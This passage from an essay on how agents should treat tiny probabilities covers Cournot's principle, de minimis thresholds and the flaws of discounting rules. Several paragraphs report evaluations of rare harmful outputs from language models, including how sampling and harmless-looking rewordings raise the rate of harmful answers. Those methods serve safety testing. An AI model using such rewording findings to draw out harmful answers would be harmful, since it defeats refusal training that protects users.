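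Bad radar doesn't make satellites safer, because noisy data make the operator less sure of a satellite's path without changing it. Randomness in the motion itself could make them safer, since a faulty thruster firing in a random direction would probably knock a satellite off a collision course.

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For an ordinary continuous probability distribution over an unknown fixed quantity, some false statement will receive at least 99% probability at least 95% of the time. They call this false confidence, and it occurs for any other pair of percentages below 100% too. A small enough region around the true value will receive no more than 1% probability at least 95% of the time. The statement that the true value lies outside that region is false, but it receives the remaining probability, which is then at least 99%.

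Most of these false statements are of no practical interest, and Balch and colleagues accept that one has to check each application. In satellite tracking, however, the small region is the set of relative positions that count as a collision. The calculation may still be right on average, since most satellites with such uncertain paths miss each other, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that it matches a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior, which initially favours no relative position over another. Even so, an operator who acts only above a fixed probability threshold can be right about nearly every encounter and overlook every collision.

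Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite's predicted position and moving a satellite if the regions overlap. Noisier data make the regions larger, so the operator becomes more cautious. An agent with a cutoff instead becomes less cautious as the data get noisier. Once it has rounded the chance of a collision to zero, it has no reason to pay for better tracking data that might reveal one.

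### Measuring rare behaviour in language models

Some of the small probabilities that matter to a designer concern the AI system's own behaviour. Developers can measure these by testing, but ordinary testing provides little information about very rare events. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 65,000 trials, its probability could be one in a million or one in a trillion.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often random text of a given kind would make a language model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They tested the methods on three small models. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10^-9 and 10^-5, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times.

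Importance sampling worked best. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this. An input that produces the rare output counts as a thousandth of a hit if it is 1,000 times more common in the test than in the original distribution. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling, and it doesn't require the tester to find an example of the rare output.

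That advantage matters for the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found on the same benchmark that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero because it never found an input that triggered the event. An agent relying on that estimate would ignore the event at any cutoff. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimates were penalized heavily. The "true" probabilities were also imprecise, because at a probability of 10^-9, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, giving a standard error of about 48%.

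Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied harmful answers from larger models. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse them. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples by using importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model they had altered to be less safe.

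In the same study, harmless-looking changes of wording could also alter the probability of a harmful answer enormously. When a request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. The worst of 25 rewordings, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, raised it to 1.5 × 10^-3. Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000 is 20 million times the original estimate, but the new estimate is 15 times the cutoff. A designer who checked only the original wording would have dismissed a risk that users could easily trigger by accident.

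Another approach is to forecast rare behaviour from a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability roughly follows a power law. For example, if the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10^-8 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^-4, the exponent has halved, so the expected probability for the most dangerous in 10,000 is about 10^-2. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

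In tests using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across their wider set of tests for the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts are useful, but a tenfold error is enough to put many risks on the wrong side of a cutoff. They also assumed that the queries after release would resemble those in the test, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

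Later methods need less access to the model or less preparation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If a tenth of the cases at each stage go on to the next, six stages give a probability of one in a million. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to either model's internals. But they generated the prompts artificially, and warn that the resulting probabilities do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

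OpenAI tests new models in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations with them before release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.4, this method was right 92% of the time about whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, among types whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. AlgeriaTech reports that the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of about ten. The method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't show that a behaviour falls below a cutoff of one in a million.

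Agents that use tools are even harder to test this way. A faithful replay may require the tester to reconstruct files, websites or other things that have changed since the original conversation (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) suggests splitting training tasks into a small sample and a much larger simulated deployment, then fine-tuning the agent so that its worst behaviour in the deployment is easier to forecast from the sample.

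## Cournot's principle and practical impossibility

An agent that knows a probability is tiny still needs a reason to treat it as zero. Cournot's principle seems to offer one. It says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Several founders of probability theory held this view, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet named it after Augustin Cournot, who defended it in 1843. But the principle is about what to expect, so an agent needs a further argument before it can ignore the event when making a choice.

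### Connecting probability to observation

Jakob Bernoulli used the idea in 1713 to connect probabilities with frequencies. He proved that over enough independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that heads will make up under 47.5% or over 52.5% of the tosses. This is still a statement about probability, so to conclude that the share of heads will fall in that range, one has to treat that outcome as morally certain, in Bernoulli's sense.

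Cournot applied the idea to physics. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but he considered this physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reports that he also seems to have been the first to state explicitly that probability theory has empirical meaning only by ruling out such events. Andrei Kolmogorov included a version of this principle in his 1933 book, which set out the modern axioms of probability. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) quotes him as saying that if an event's probability is very small, one can be "practically certain" that it will not occur when the experiment is carried out only once.

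The principle also lets data refute a model. A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails. But suppose a researcher chooses 20 heads in a row as the test before tossing the coin, and then gets 20 heads. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts. By Cournot's principle, it would not have happened with a fair coin, so the researcher can reject that model.

Shafer and Vovk call this the strong form of the principle. In the weak form, improbable events merely happen rarely over many trials. The weak form is safer, but it doesn't support a conclusion from a single experiment, which might be one of the rare exceptions. Kolmogorov thought one could dismiss this possibility only with some reason to assume the case had no special features. That is hard to assume when somebody else has picked the case, as Pascal's mugger does.

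How small a probability must be to count as negligible depends on the setting. In 1939, Borel set the limit at 10^-6 on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale. One reason to distinguish these scales is that an event has more chances to happen on a larger one. If each of eight billion people has a 10^-6 chance of suffering some event, any one person can expect to escape it, but a world government should expect 8,000 cases.

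Monton's cutoff is half of Borel's terrestrial limit. The 10^-16 probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise is negligible on Borel's terrestrial scale but not on his cosmic one, and it is unclear which scale applies.

### Why someone must name the event in advance

Improbable events happen all the time. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, yet one of them is certain to win. If ticket 271,828 wins, that is no evidence that anyone rigged the draw, unless somebody had written down that number beforehand, in which case it would be strong evidence.

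*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that the principle also fails if someone names too many events or repeats the trial too often. In a lottery with a million tickets, someone who names half of them has a 50% chance of including the winner, and someone who names one ticket has a 63% chance of seeing it win at least once in a million draws.

Cournot's principle is a poor basis for a general cutoff because it covers a few events that somebody chose for a reason. An agent with a general cutoff discards every outcome below it, including a win for each ticket in a million-ticket lottery.

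### The betting version

Shafer and Vovk restate the principle in terms of bets. Someone who doubts a model starts with a fixed sum and bets at the odds the model implies, never risking more than they have. If the model is right, a strategy chosen in advance will not multiply the starting sum by a large factor. The chance of multiplying it by K or more is at most 1/K. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.95, where some strategy multiplies the bettor's money by 20 if the event does not happen.

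To test whether a coin is fair, a bettor could start with $1 and stake everything on heads at each toss. A single tail would wipe out the money, but 20 heads in a row would turn it into $1,048,576. The more money the bettor makes, the stronger the evidence that the coin isn't fair.

The same method deals with the lottery. If a $1 ticket pays $1 million, someone who buys one ticket and wins has multiplied their money by a million. Someone who buys every ticket is certain to win but only gets their money back. The total stake therefore reflects how many events the bettor named.

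Shafer also replaces practical certainty with prediction, and allows only predictions that a simple betting strategy can support. A lottery that draws five numbers from 90 in order has about 5.3 billion possible results, and nobody can make a separate prediction about each one.

### From prediction to choice

Some critics reject the principle even as a guide to what will happen. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued in 1886 that a very improbable event is still possible, and that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as other unlikely things. Shafer and Vovk think the disagreement can look like a quibble about words, since Cournot and von Kries would both act as if the event will not happen.

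That may be true of a scientist testing a model, but not of everyone who has to act. A homeowner can confidently predict that their house won't burn down this year and still buy insurance. An engineer can predict that a valve with a one-in-a-million chance of failure will hold. But if failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $1,000, and the engineer would be foolish to skip a $1 inspection.

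An agent that moves from "this will not happen" to "this should have no weight in my choice" must also assume that nothing it could gain or lose would be large enough to matter at that probability. That assumption is in dispute in Pascal's mugging, and Cournot's principle doesn't settle whether it is true.

Shafer calls all probabilities and expected values forecasts, but he calls only some of the high probabilities predictions. An agent can predict that a lottery ticket will lose while still forecasting a one-in-a-million chance that it will win. If the prize is $1 million, that forecast makes $1 a fair price for the ticket. If the agent replaced the forecast with zero, it would be willing to sell such tickets for a cent each, and a customer could buy all million of them for $10,000 and collect $1 million.

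### The lottery paradox

The lottery is also a problem for the more modest idea that an agent should accept any sufficiently probable statement as true and reason from it. Suppose the agent accepts any statement with a probability of at least 99.9999%. It then accepts of each of the million tickets that it will lose. If it also accepts whatever follows from these statements together, it must accept that no ticket will win, although it knows that one will. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in a larger lottery.

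This is the lottery paradox. Shafer reports that many mathematicians and philosophers today consider it decisive against Cournot's principle. *Generalization of the Born rule* (2008) avoids the contradiction by applying the principle only to a given event, so one cannot infer that all the events in a collection will happen just because each is nearly certain.

An agent could follow the same policy and refuse to combine the claims it has accepted. But it would then struggle to plan, since a plan with 100 steps may need 100 assumptions to be true at once. Some philosophers have instead looked for reasons other than low probability to ignore a possibility.

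### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, starts from two ordinary judgements. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, despite a tiny risk of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, however many tickets there were. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than the drive is, so any probability cutoff that lets an agent ignore the risk from the drive also lets it ignore the risk from the lottery.

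Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, explains the difference by how much special explanation each death would need. A fatal accident on a short drive would mean that something had gone wrong, such as the brakes failing. The marked ticket could come up as easily as any other. Smith ranks possibilities by their abnormality, from 0 for the most normal upwards, and the ranks obey the rule

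ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

The agent discards outcomes whose abnormality exceeds a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and maximizes expected utility. Some ticket has to win the lottery, so "ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or …" has abnormality 0. If a win by any ticket is equally normal, each of these outcomes must also have abnormality 0, and the agent can't ignore any of them.

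This blocks the lottery paradox and lets the agent ignore a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless it hands over its wallet. But it doesn't help with the St Petersburg game, because if every sequence of tosses is equally normal, the agent can't ignore even a run of 100 tails.

Critics have objected that the most severe dangers are often the most abnormal, such as extremely high levels of radon in building materials. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high level of radon in one sample would need special explanation if that sample had tested clean, but not merely because the average level is low. He accepts that an agent may ignore some extremely severe outcomes. For example, a driver choosing between two shops needn't consider that the route to one has a slightly higher chance of a collision with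 a diplomat's car that indirectly leads to nuclear war.

Smith himself raised the harder problem that abnormality doesn't accumulate across risks as probability does. Suppose a damaged roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any of them fails. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of collapsing. But if each failure would be equally abnormal, a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of one particular support. With 1,000 supports, the roof would be 99.996% likely to collapse, and an agent following the rule could still treat it as safe.

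Smith left this problem open in 2022. *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith 2026) argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid criticisms based on the idea that risks add up. But an agent responsible for a system with thousands of parts would need to account fully for how risks add up.

### Mugger and Moonshot

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers, each made in exchange for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our understanding of the world, while magic would overturn it.

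Kaczmarek first considers letting an agent ignore any possibility that is far enough from its model of the world. This goes wrong if the agent is unsure which model is right. In Kaczmarek's example, the agent has 49% credence in each of two models and 2% in a third, and each model favours a different event. The average distance is about 102 for the events favoured by the two leading models and about 98 for the third event. With a cutoff of 100, the agent would ignore the first two events and treat the third as certain, despite having only 2% credence in the model that favours it.

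The revised rule lets the agent ignore an outcome only if the models in which it occurs together receive a tiny share of the agent's credence. This handles the example but brings back a probability cutoff, now applied to models instead of outcomes. If the cutoff is high, the agent ignores the chance that its main theories are badly wrong, and Ord and colleagues showed that this chance can account for most of a very small risk. If the cutoff is low, the mugger needs only a story that fits some model with credence just above it.

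Kaczmarek also admits that merely permitting an agent to ignore outlandish outcomes has an odd result. If one of two equally unlikely magical bets has twice the prize of the other, the agent could ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. A designer could prevent this by requiring the agent to ignore both prizes. Another difficulty is how to measure distance from the actual world. Ebert, Smith and Durbach argue that a conception of risk based on such distances is ill-suited to the roles risk has to play.

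### Acting on what the agent knows

Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) starts from the ideas that knowledge should guide action and that people know many non-trivial things. On this approach, an agent first rules out whatever it knows to be false, then maximizes expected utility over what remains. For example, if a player of Cramer's coin game knows that the first head will come within 20 tosses, the game is worth about 10 coins instead of infinitely many.

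Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know such a thing. Many deny that someone can know a lottery ticket will lose just because the odds against it are long. Friedman and Turri found in experiments that people were less willing to attribute knowledge to someone who relied on probabilities than to someone who relied on perception. If long odds can't give someone knowledge, the player doesn't know that the first head will come within 20 tosses, and the St Petersburg game is as valuable as before. But if they can, there must be some probability at which they do, and the lottery paradox returns.

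Kosonen gives a more practical objection, drawing on unpublished work with Tomi Francis. Ticket A pays a great prize to someone who guesses all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one for guessing at least five. An agent holding ticket B knows that ticket A would win nothing, but doesn't know this about ticket B. If it guesses at least five numbers correctly, someone will offer to exchange ticket B for ticket A. The agent will accept, because by then it will no longer know that ticket A is worthless. For all it knows, the other two guesses are right as well.

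The agent can foresee this. Since it now regards ticket A as worthless, it will pay to prevent the later offer, spending money to keep a ticket it could have kept for free.

Kosonen notes that the agent might avoid this problem if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it. It would then have to know in advance that no future evidence could destroy its knowledge. Either it wouldn't know that ticket A will lose, and would have to count that ticket's small chance of winning after all, or it would also know that it won't guess five numbers, and would have to dismiss ticket B's much likelier prize. In both cases the agent would have no reason to pay.

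Brian Weatherson argues in *Knowledge* (2024) that an agent can take whatever it knows as given when deciding what to do, and that what it knows depends partly on its interests. This fits the insurance case, since a homeowner might know that the house won't burn down when planning a party but not when deciding whether to insure it. But if an agent can lose knowledge when the stakes rise, the mugger may again only have to promise more.

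## Discarding unlikely outcomes or unlikely states

An agent that relies on a plain probability cutoff has to apply it to something, and the obvious candidates are the possible outcomes of each option. In naive discounting, the agent evaluates an option in four steps:

1. List the option's possible outcomes, with the probability and utility of each.
2. Drop every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff t.
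3. Divide each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities, so that they add up to one again.
4. Multiply each remaining outcome's utility by its new probability, and add up the results.

For every option, the agent drops outcomes less likely than a threshold t, rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one, and calculates the expected utility. It then chooses the option with the highest result. Suppose t is 1/10,000 and a ticket pays $10 with a probability of one half, $1 million with a probability of 1/20,000, and otherwise nothing. If a dollar is worth one util, an expected utility maximizer values the ticket at $55. The agent drops the $1 million outcome, divides the other probabilities by 0.99995, and values the ticket at just over $5.

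The procedure doesn't specify how finely to divide the possibilities in step 1, and it allows the agent to drop different possibilities for different options in step 2. Most of its problems come from one of these two features.

### When every outcome is negligible

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which someone picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N, and the player receives that many dollars. If N is 99,998, there are 100,000 possible results, each with a probability of 1/100,000. The player loses a dollar in one of them, breaks even in another and wins money in the rest, and the average prize is almost $50,000. But an agent with Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000 drops every result, and then has to divide by zero in step 3.

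The agent could lower its cutoff until it no longer discards every outcome. That works for Pruss's game, but not for an ideal dart that lands on a random point of a board where every point pays a different amount. Each point has a probability of zero, so any cutoff above zero discards them all. Kosonen allows that one might not worry about such cases, because they are rare in practice.

Lowering the cutoff also makes the agent consider other possibilities that it had good reason to ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines a military commander called Morris, who has an absolute duty not to kill civilians and wants to test a missile. Morris ignores probabilities below 0.003. The chance that the missile will malfunction and kill people is slightly less than that, so he may fire it. Suppose he will also receive one of 1,000 different prizes if the test goes well.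 Each prize has a probability of just under 0.001, so he has to lower his cutoff below that to avoid ignoring every possible result. But then the malfunction counts too, so the rule forbids the test even though the prizes made it more attractive.

### Grouping outcomes together

Kosonen's preferred fix is to treat two outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. An agent that cares only whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace then has two outcomes to consider, with probabilities of 1/13 and 12/13.

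This doesn't help with Pruss's game, where every prize has a different value. It can also fail when the stakes are serious. Another of Barrington's commanders, Boris, has a missile with a 0.004 chance of hitting a building that contains 100 civilians. That is above the cutoff of 0.003, so he must not test it. Doris has an identical missile, but if hers malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Each outcome has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and may test the missile. She could group the two outcomes and reach the same answer as Boris if she regarded all killings of civilians as equally forbidden. But if she cares how many people die, she can't group them, because 99 deaths and 101 deaths have different utilities.

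The same problem could arise with a risk to everyone. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate that there is a one-in-six risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, in the next 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about one in five million for any given hour. If each extra hour adds a little utility to the world, a catastrophe at two o'clock is a slightly different outcome from one at three, and an agent with Buffon's cutoff would ignore the risk in every hour. Kosonen thinks it would be mad to ignore a large risk for this reason, but finds it hard to see how naive discounting can avoid doing so.

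The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes before discarding any. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the agent can either take one unit of utility for certain or gamble. The gamble has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of yielding 10 million units and the same chance of yielding nine million. Each outcome's probability is below the cutoff, but together they have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and an average value of 9.5 million units. The gamble is therefore worth about 12.7 units, and the agent accepts it.

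But if the smaller prize is a single unit instead of nine million, the average is still about five million and the gamble is still worth about 6.7 units. Nearly all of that value comes from a prize the agent had decided to ignore. The essay therefore lets the agent combine only outcomes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. The gamble with the one-unit prize is then worth nothing, while the one with the nine-million-unit prize is still worth 12.7.

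The agent also needs a rule for where to start combining outcomes. Suppose three prizes of one million, five million and 20 million units each have a probability of 0.6 in a million. The middle prize is within a factor of ten of both the others, but the smallest and largest are not within a factor of ten of each other. The gamble is worth 15 units if the agent combines the middle prize with the largest, and 3.6 units if it combines the middle prize with the smallest. An agent that could have 10 units for certain would therefore gamble in the first case and refuse in the second.

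*Some thoughts on fanaticism* concedes that its rule fails on a gamble with two million equally likely outcomes, each 100 times as large as the one before. No two are close enough to combine, so the agent discards them all. The essay argues that no theory evaluates this gamble sensibly, since even its expected value is many orders of magnitude away from almost every outcome. That seems fair, and a designer could probably accept the failure. The bigger problem is that the designer now has to choose a tolerance as well as a cutoff, with no additional theory to guide the choice.

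### A free chance of a million dollars

Naive discounting can violate statewise dominance even when the outcomes are few and clearly distinct. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000,000 with a probability just below the cutoff, and otherwise nothing. The agent ignores the million, so it values the ticket the same as no ticket and has no reason to take it even for free. This violates statewise dominance because the ticket is better in one state and no worse in any other.

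Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, raise the same objection to rules used in risk analysis, where a de minimis risk is one small enough to ignore. To show that the problem could come up in real life, they imagine an analyst who ranks two paints for a playground purely by their risks to health. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is low enough, the rule ranks the paints as equal and gives the analyst no reason to choose the safer one, even if it costs no more.

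One defence of discounting leaves the rule as it is. According to Kosonen, Monton argues that violations of statewise dominance should not count against discounting because expected utility theory violates it too. But expected utility theory does so only for states of probability zero, whereas if enough agents ignore an event with a probability of 1/20,000, it will eventually happen to one of them.

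Martin Smith's own rule ignores abnormal states instead of improbable ones. He answers that if an agent may legitimately ignore a state, it may also regard two options that differ only in that state as equivalent. This is consistent but hard to accept in the case of the paints, where the analyst could remove a risk of cancer without giving anything up.

### A tie-breaker that never comes into play

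A natural response is to use the small probabilities to break ties, as lexical discounting does. The agent then takes the free ticket and chooses the safer paint.

But Kosonen shows that lexical discounting violates statewise dominance in a different case. The example uses an implausibly high cutoff of 0.03 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| State | Probability | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
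| 1 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

B differs from A only in state 2, where it pays $100 instead of $10, so B is clearly better. Its expected value is $6.90, compared with $6.00 for A.

The agent sees A as a 0.50 chance of $10, a 0.01 chance of $100 and a 0.49 chance of nothing. It drops the $100 and rescales:

A = (0.50 × 10) / 0.99 ≈ 5.05

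It sees B as a 0.49 chance of $10, a 0.02 chance of $100 and a 0.49 chance of nothing. The $100 is still below the cutoff, so

B = (0.49 × 10) / 0.98 = 5.00

The agent chooses A. There is no tie, so it never consults the tie-breaker.

This happens because the agent counts the $10 that A pays in state 2 together with the $10 from state 1. B replaces the $10 in state 2 with a larger prize, which the agent ignores because that outcome is too unlikely. The agent would therefore pay up to about five cents to stop someone from raising the state 2 prize from $10 to $100, and just as much if the new prize were $100 million.

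### Ignoring the same states for every option

Lexical discounting goes wrong because the agent ignores state 2 when it evaluates B but not when it evaluates A. In state discounting, it applies the cutoff to the states themselves. It would then ignore states 2 and 3 for both options. In the two states that remain, A and B pay the same, so each is worth $5 and the tie-breaker favours B. (All the versions of state discounting discussed below use ordinary expected utility to break ties.)

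State discounting also changes what an agent ignores in more ordinary decisions. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance of a catastrophe and a safety measure would reduce that chance by one in a million. If the agent applies the cutoff to outcomes, the catastrophe is far too likely to ignore, so the agent counts the whole reduction in the measure's favor. If it applies the cutoff to states, it distinguishes between states where the catastrophe happens with or without the measure, states where it happens in neither case, and a state where the measure prevents it. Because that last state has a probability of one in a million, an agent with Buffon's cutoff ignores it and won't give up even a little to take the measure.

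Kosonen's interview gives an example where state discounting goes badly wrong. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, they will probably succeed. But firing has a small downside, and each system is very unlikely to make the difference, so a state discounter in charge of any one of them would not fire. If all the operators follow the rule, the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth.

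State discounting also needs a way to divide up states, because anyone can describe a state finely enough to make its probability negligible. The agent can again group states by utility, but a state has a separate utility for each option, so the grouping depends on which options the agent is comparing. Kosonen considers three ways of handling this, and each has its own problem.

### Cycles and menus

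The agent could compare its options two at a time and group the states afresh for each pair. This is pairwise state discounting. In Kosonen's example, the cutoff is 0.02, a probability of exactly 0.02 counts, and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. The agent has three options:

- A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

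When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state, because each option pays the same on both. This state has a probability of 0.02, so the agent considers it, and A wins by $20 to $10. When C is also an option, the agent has to treat the two numbers as separate states, because C pays $1,000 on one of them and $1 on the other. Number 1 then has a probability of only 0.01, so the agent ignores it. The table gives the results, including a row for all three options together.

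| Options compared | Separate states | Ignored | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–2, 3–100 | None | A $20, B $10 |
| B and C | 1, 2–100 | 1 | B $10, C $1 |
| C and A | 1, 2, 3–100 | 1 and 2 | C $1, A $0 |
| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3–100 | 1 and 2 | B $10, C $1, A $0 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This violates acyclicity, a weaker condition than transitivity that only forbids cycles of preference. Cyclic preferences are the classic target for a money pump. An expected utility maximizer values A at $20, C at $10.99 and B at $10, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

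Set-dependent state discounting avoids the circle by applying to the whole menu of options at once, as in the last row of the table. The agent chooses A when the menu contains only A and B, but adding C makes it switch to B, even though it never chooses C. The value it places on A falls from $20 to nothing because C pays different amounts on the numbers 1 and 2.

Kosonen points out that this breaks two principles that many people find plausible. Under contraction consistency, an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed, but B stops being acceptable once C is removed. Under strong expansion consistency, if A is acceptable on a short menu that includes B, then B should be acceptable on a longer menu only if A is too.

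Menu dependence would make an artificial agent hard to predict. Many agents generate their own candidate plans, and including a useless plan could change which of the others an agent carried out. Anyone who could add options could also steer the agent without offering anything worth choosing.

Adjusting the cutoff to suit the options causes similar trouble. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician with an absolute duty not to kill patients has a vaccine with a one-in-100-million chance of being deadly. Adding a certain chemical turns the vaccine pink and raises that chance to one in a million. With a cutoff of one in 500,000, the clinician ignores both risks and has no reason to avoid the pink vaccine. Lowering the cutoff to one in 50 million fixes this, because the clinician then ignores only the original vaccine's risk and ranks that vaccine first, no vaccine second and the pink vaccine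 last.

Then a batch of blue vaccine arrives, with only a one-in-a-billion chance of being deadly. To prefer it to the original, the clinician has to lower the cutoff again so that the original's risk counts. The blue vaccine then ranks first, as it should, but the original now ranks below no vaccine at all, only because a safer one is available.

A discounter can avoid this particular case by assigning death a large but finite disutility. It can then leave the cutoff where it was, and expected utility will break the tie in favour of the safer vaccine.

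### The same odds on two different coins

A designer might fix in advance a single list of states for the agent to ignore in every decision. The agent's preferences could not be cyclic, since each option would get a score and a tie-breaking score that didn't depend on the other options. The agent would also respect statewise dominance, at least where the improvement had a probability above zero. Smith makes this point about dominance in defence of his own rule, under which the agent ignores the same abnormal states for every action. With expected utility as a tie-breaker, it never selects a dominated action.

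Kosonen's two-coin case shows a problem that would remain if the agent used probability to identify which states to ignore. Option A depends on one coin and option B on another. The cutoff is again 0.03.

| Result of the coin | Payment | Chance with A's coin | Chance with B's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Tails | $0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Edge | $100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Both options have a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, and B has twice the chance of paying $100. So B is better by stochastic dominance.

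The two coins together have nine possible results. The agent ignores the five in which either coin lands on its edge, because each has a probability of 0.02 or less. That leaves the four in which each coin lands heads or tails. Given that neither coin lands on its edge, A's coin has about a 50.5% chance of heads and B's has exactly 50%. The agent therefore values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, and chooses A. The pairwise and set-dependent versions give the same answer.

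The odds and payments are the same as in the four-state example, where state discounting chose B. The only difference is that the options there depended on the same event, while here they depend on separate coins. An engineer who tested each option many times and recorded how often it paid each amount could not predict the agent's choice from those records.

Someone would also have to write the fixed list. Boris and Doris would still get different answers if the list had one entry for Boris's building and two for Doris's. Someone who wanted an agent to ignore a danger could divide it into enough entries that each was improbable enough to discard. A fixed list might be manageable for a machine with a short list of known faults, but a general-purpose agent will keep meeting situations that its designer never listed.

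### Comparing each option with doing nothing

Baseline state discounting is meant to avoid menu dependence without a fixed list. The agent compares each option separately with a baseline, which is normally what would happen if it did nothing. It groups the states for that comparison, drops the unlikely ones and calculates the option's value, which therefore doesn't depend on the other options on the menu.

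Kosonen tests this with a random number from 1 to 100 and a cutoff of 0.03. Doing nothing pays nothing.

| Number | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | $0 | $0 |

When the agent compares A with doing nothing, it puts 50 in the same state as the numbers from 1 to 49 and ignores only 51. When it compares B with doing nothing, it puts 50 in the same state as 51 and ignores both. The values are again $5.05 for A and $5.00 for B, so the agent chooses A even though B is at least as good for every number and better for one.

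If doing nothing has the same result in every state, grouping the states in this way is the same as grouping the option's outcomes by utility. Baseline state discounting is then equivalent to lexical discounting and has the same fault. It also requires the designer to define doing nothing, which is easy for a gambler who can walk away but much harder for an agent that is driving a car.

### What disappears with an ignored state

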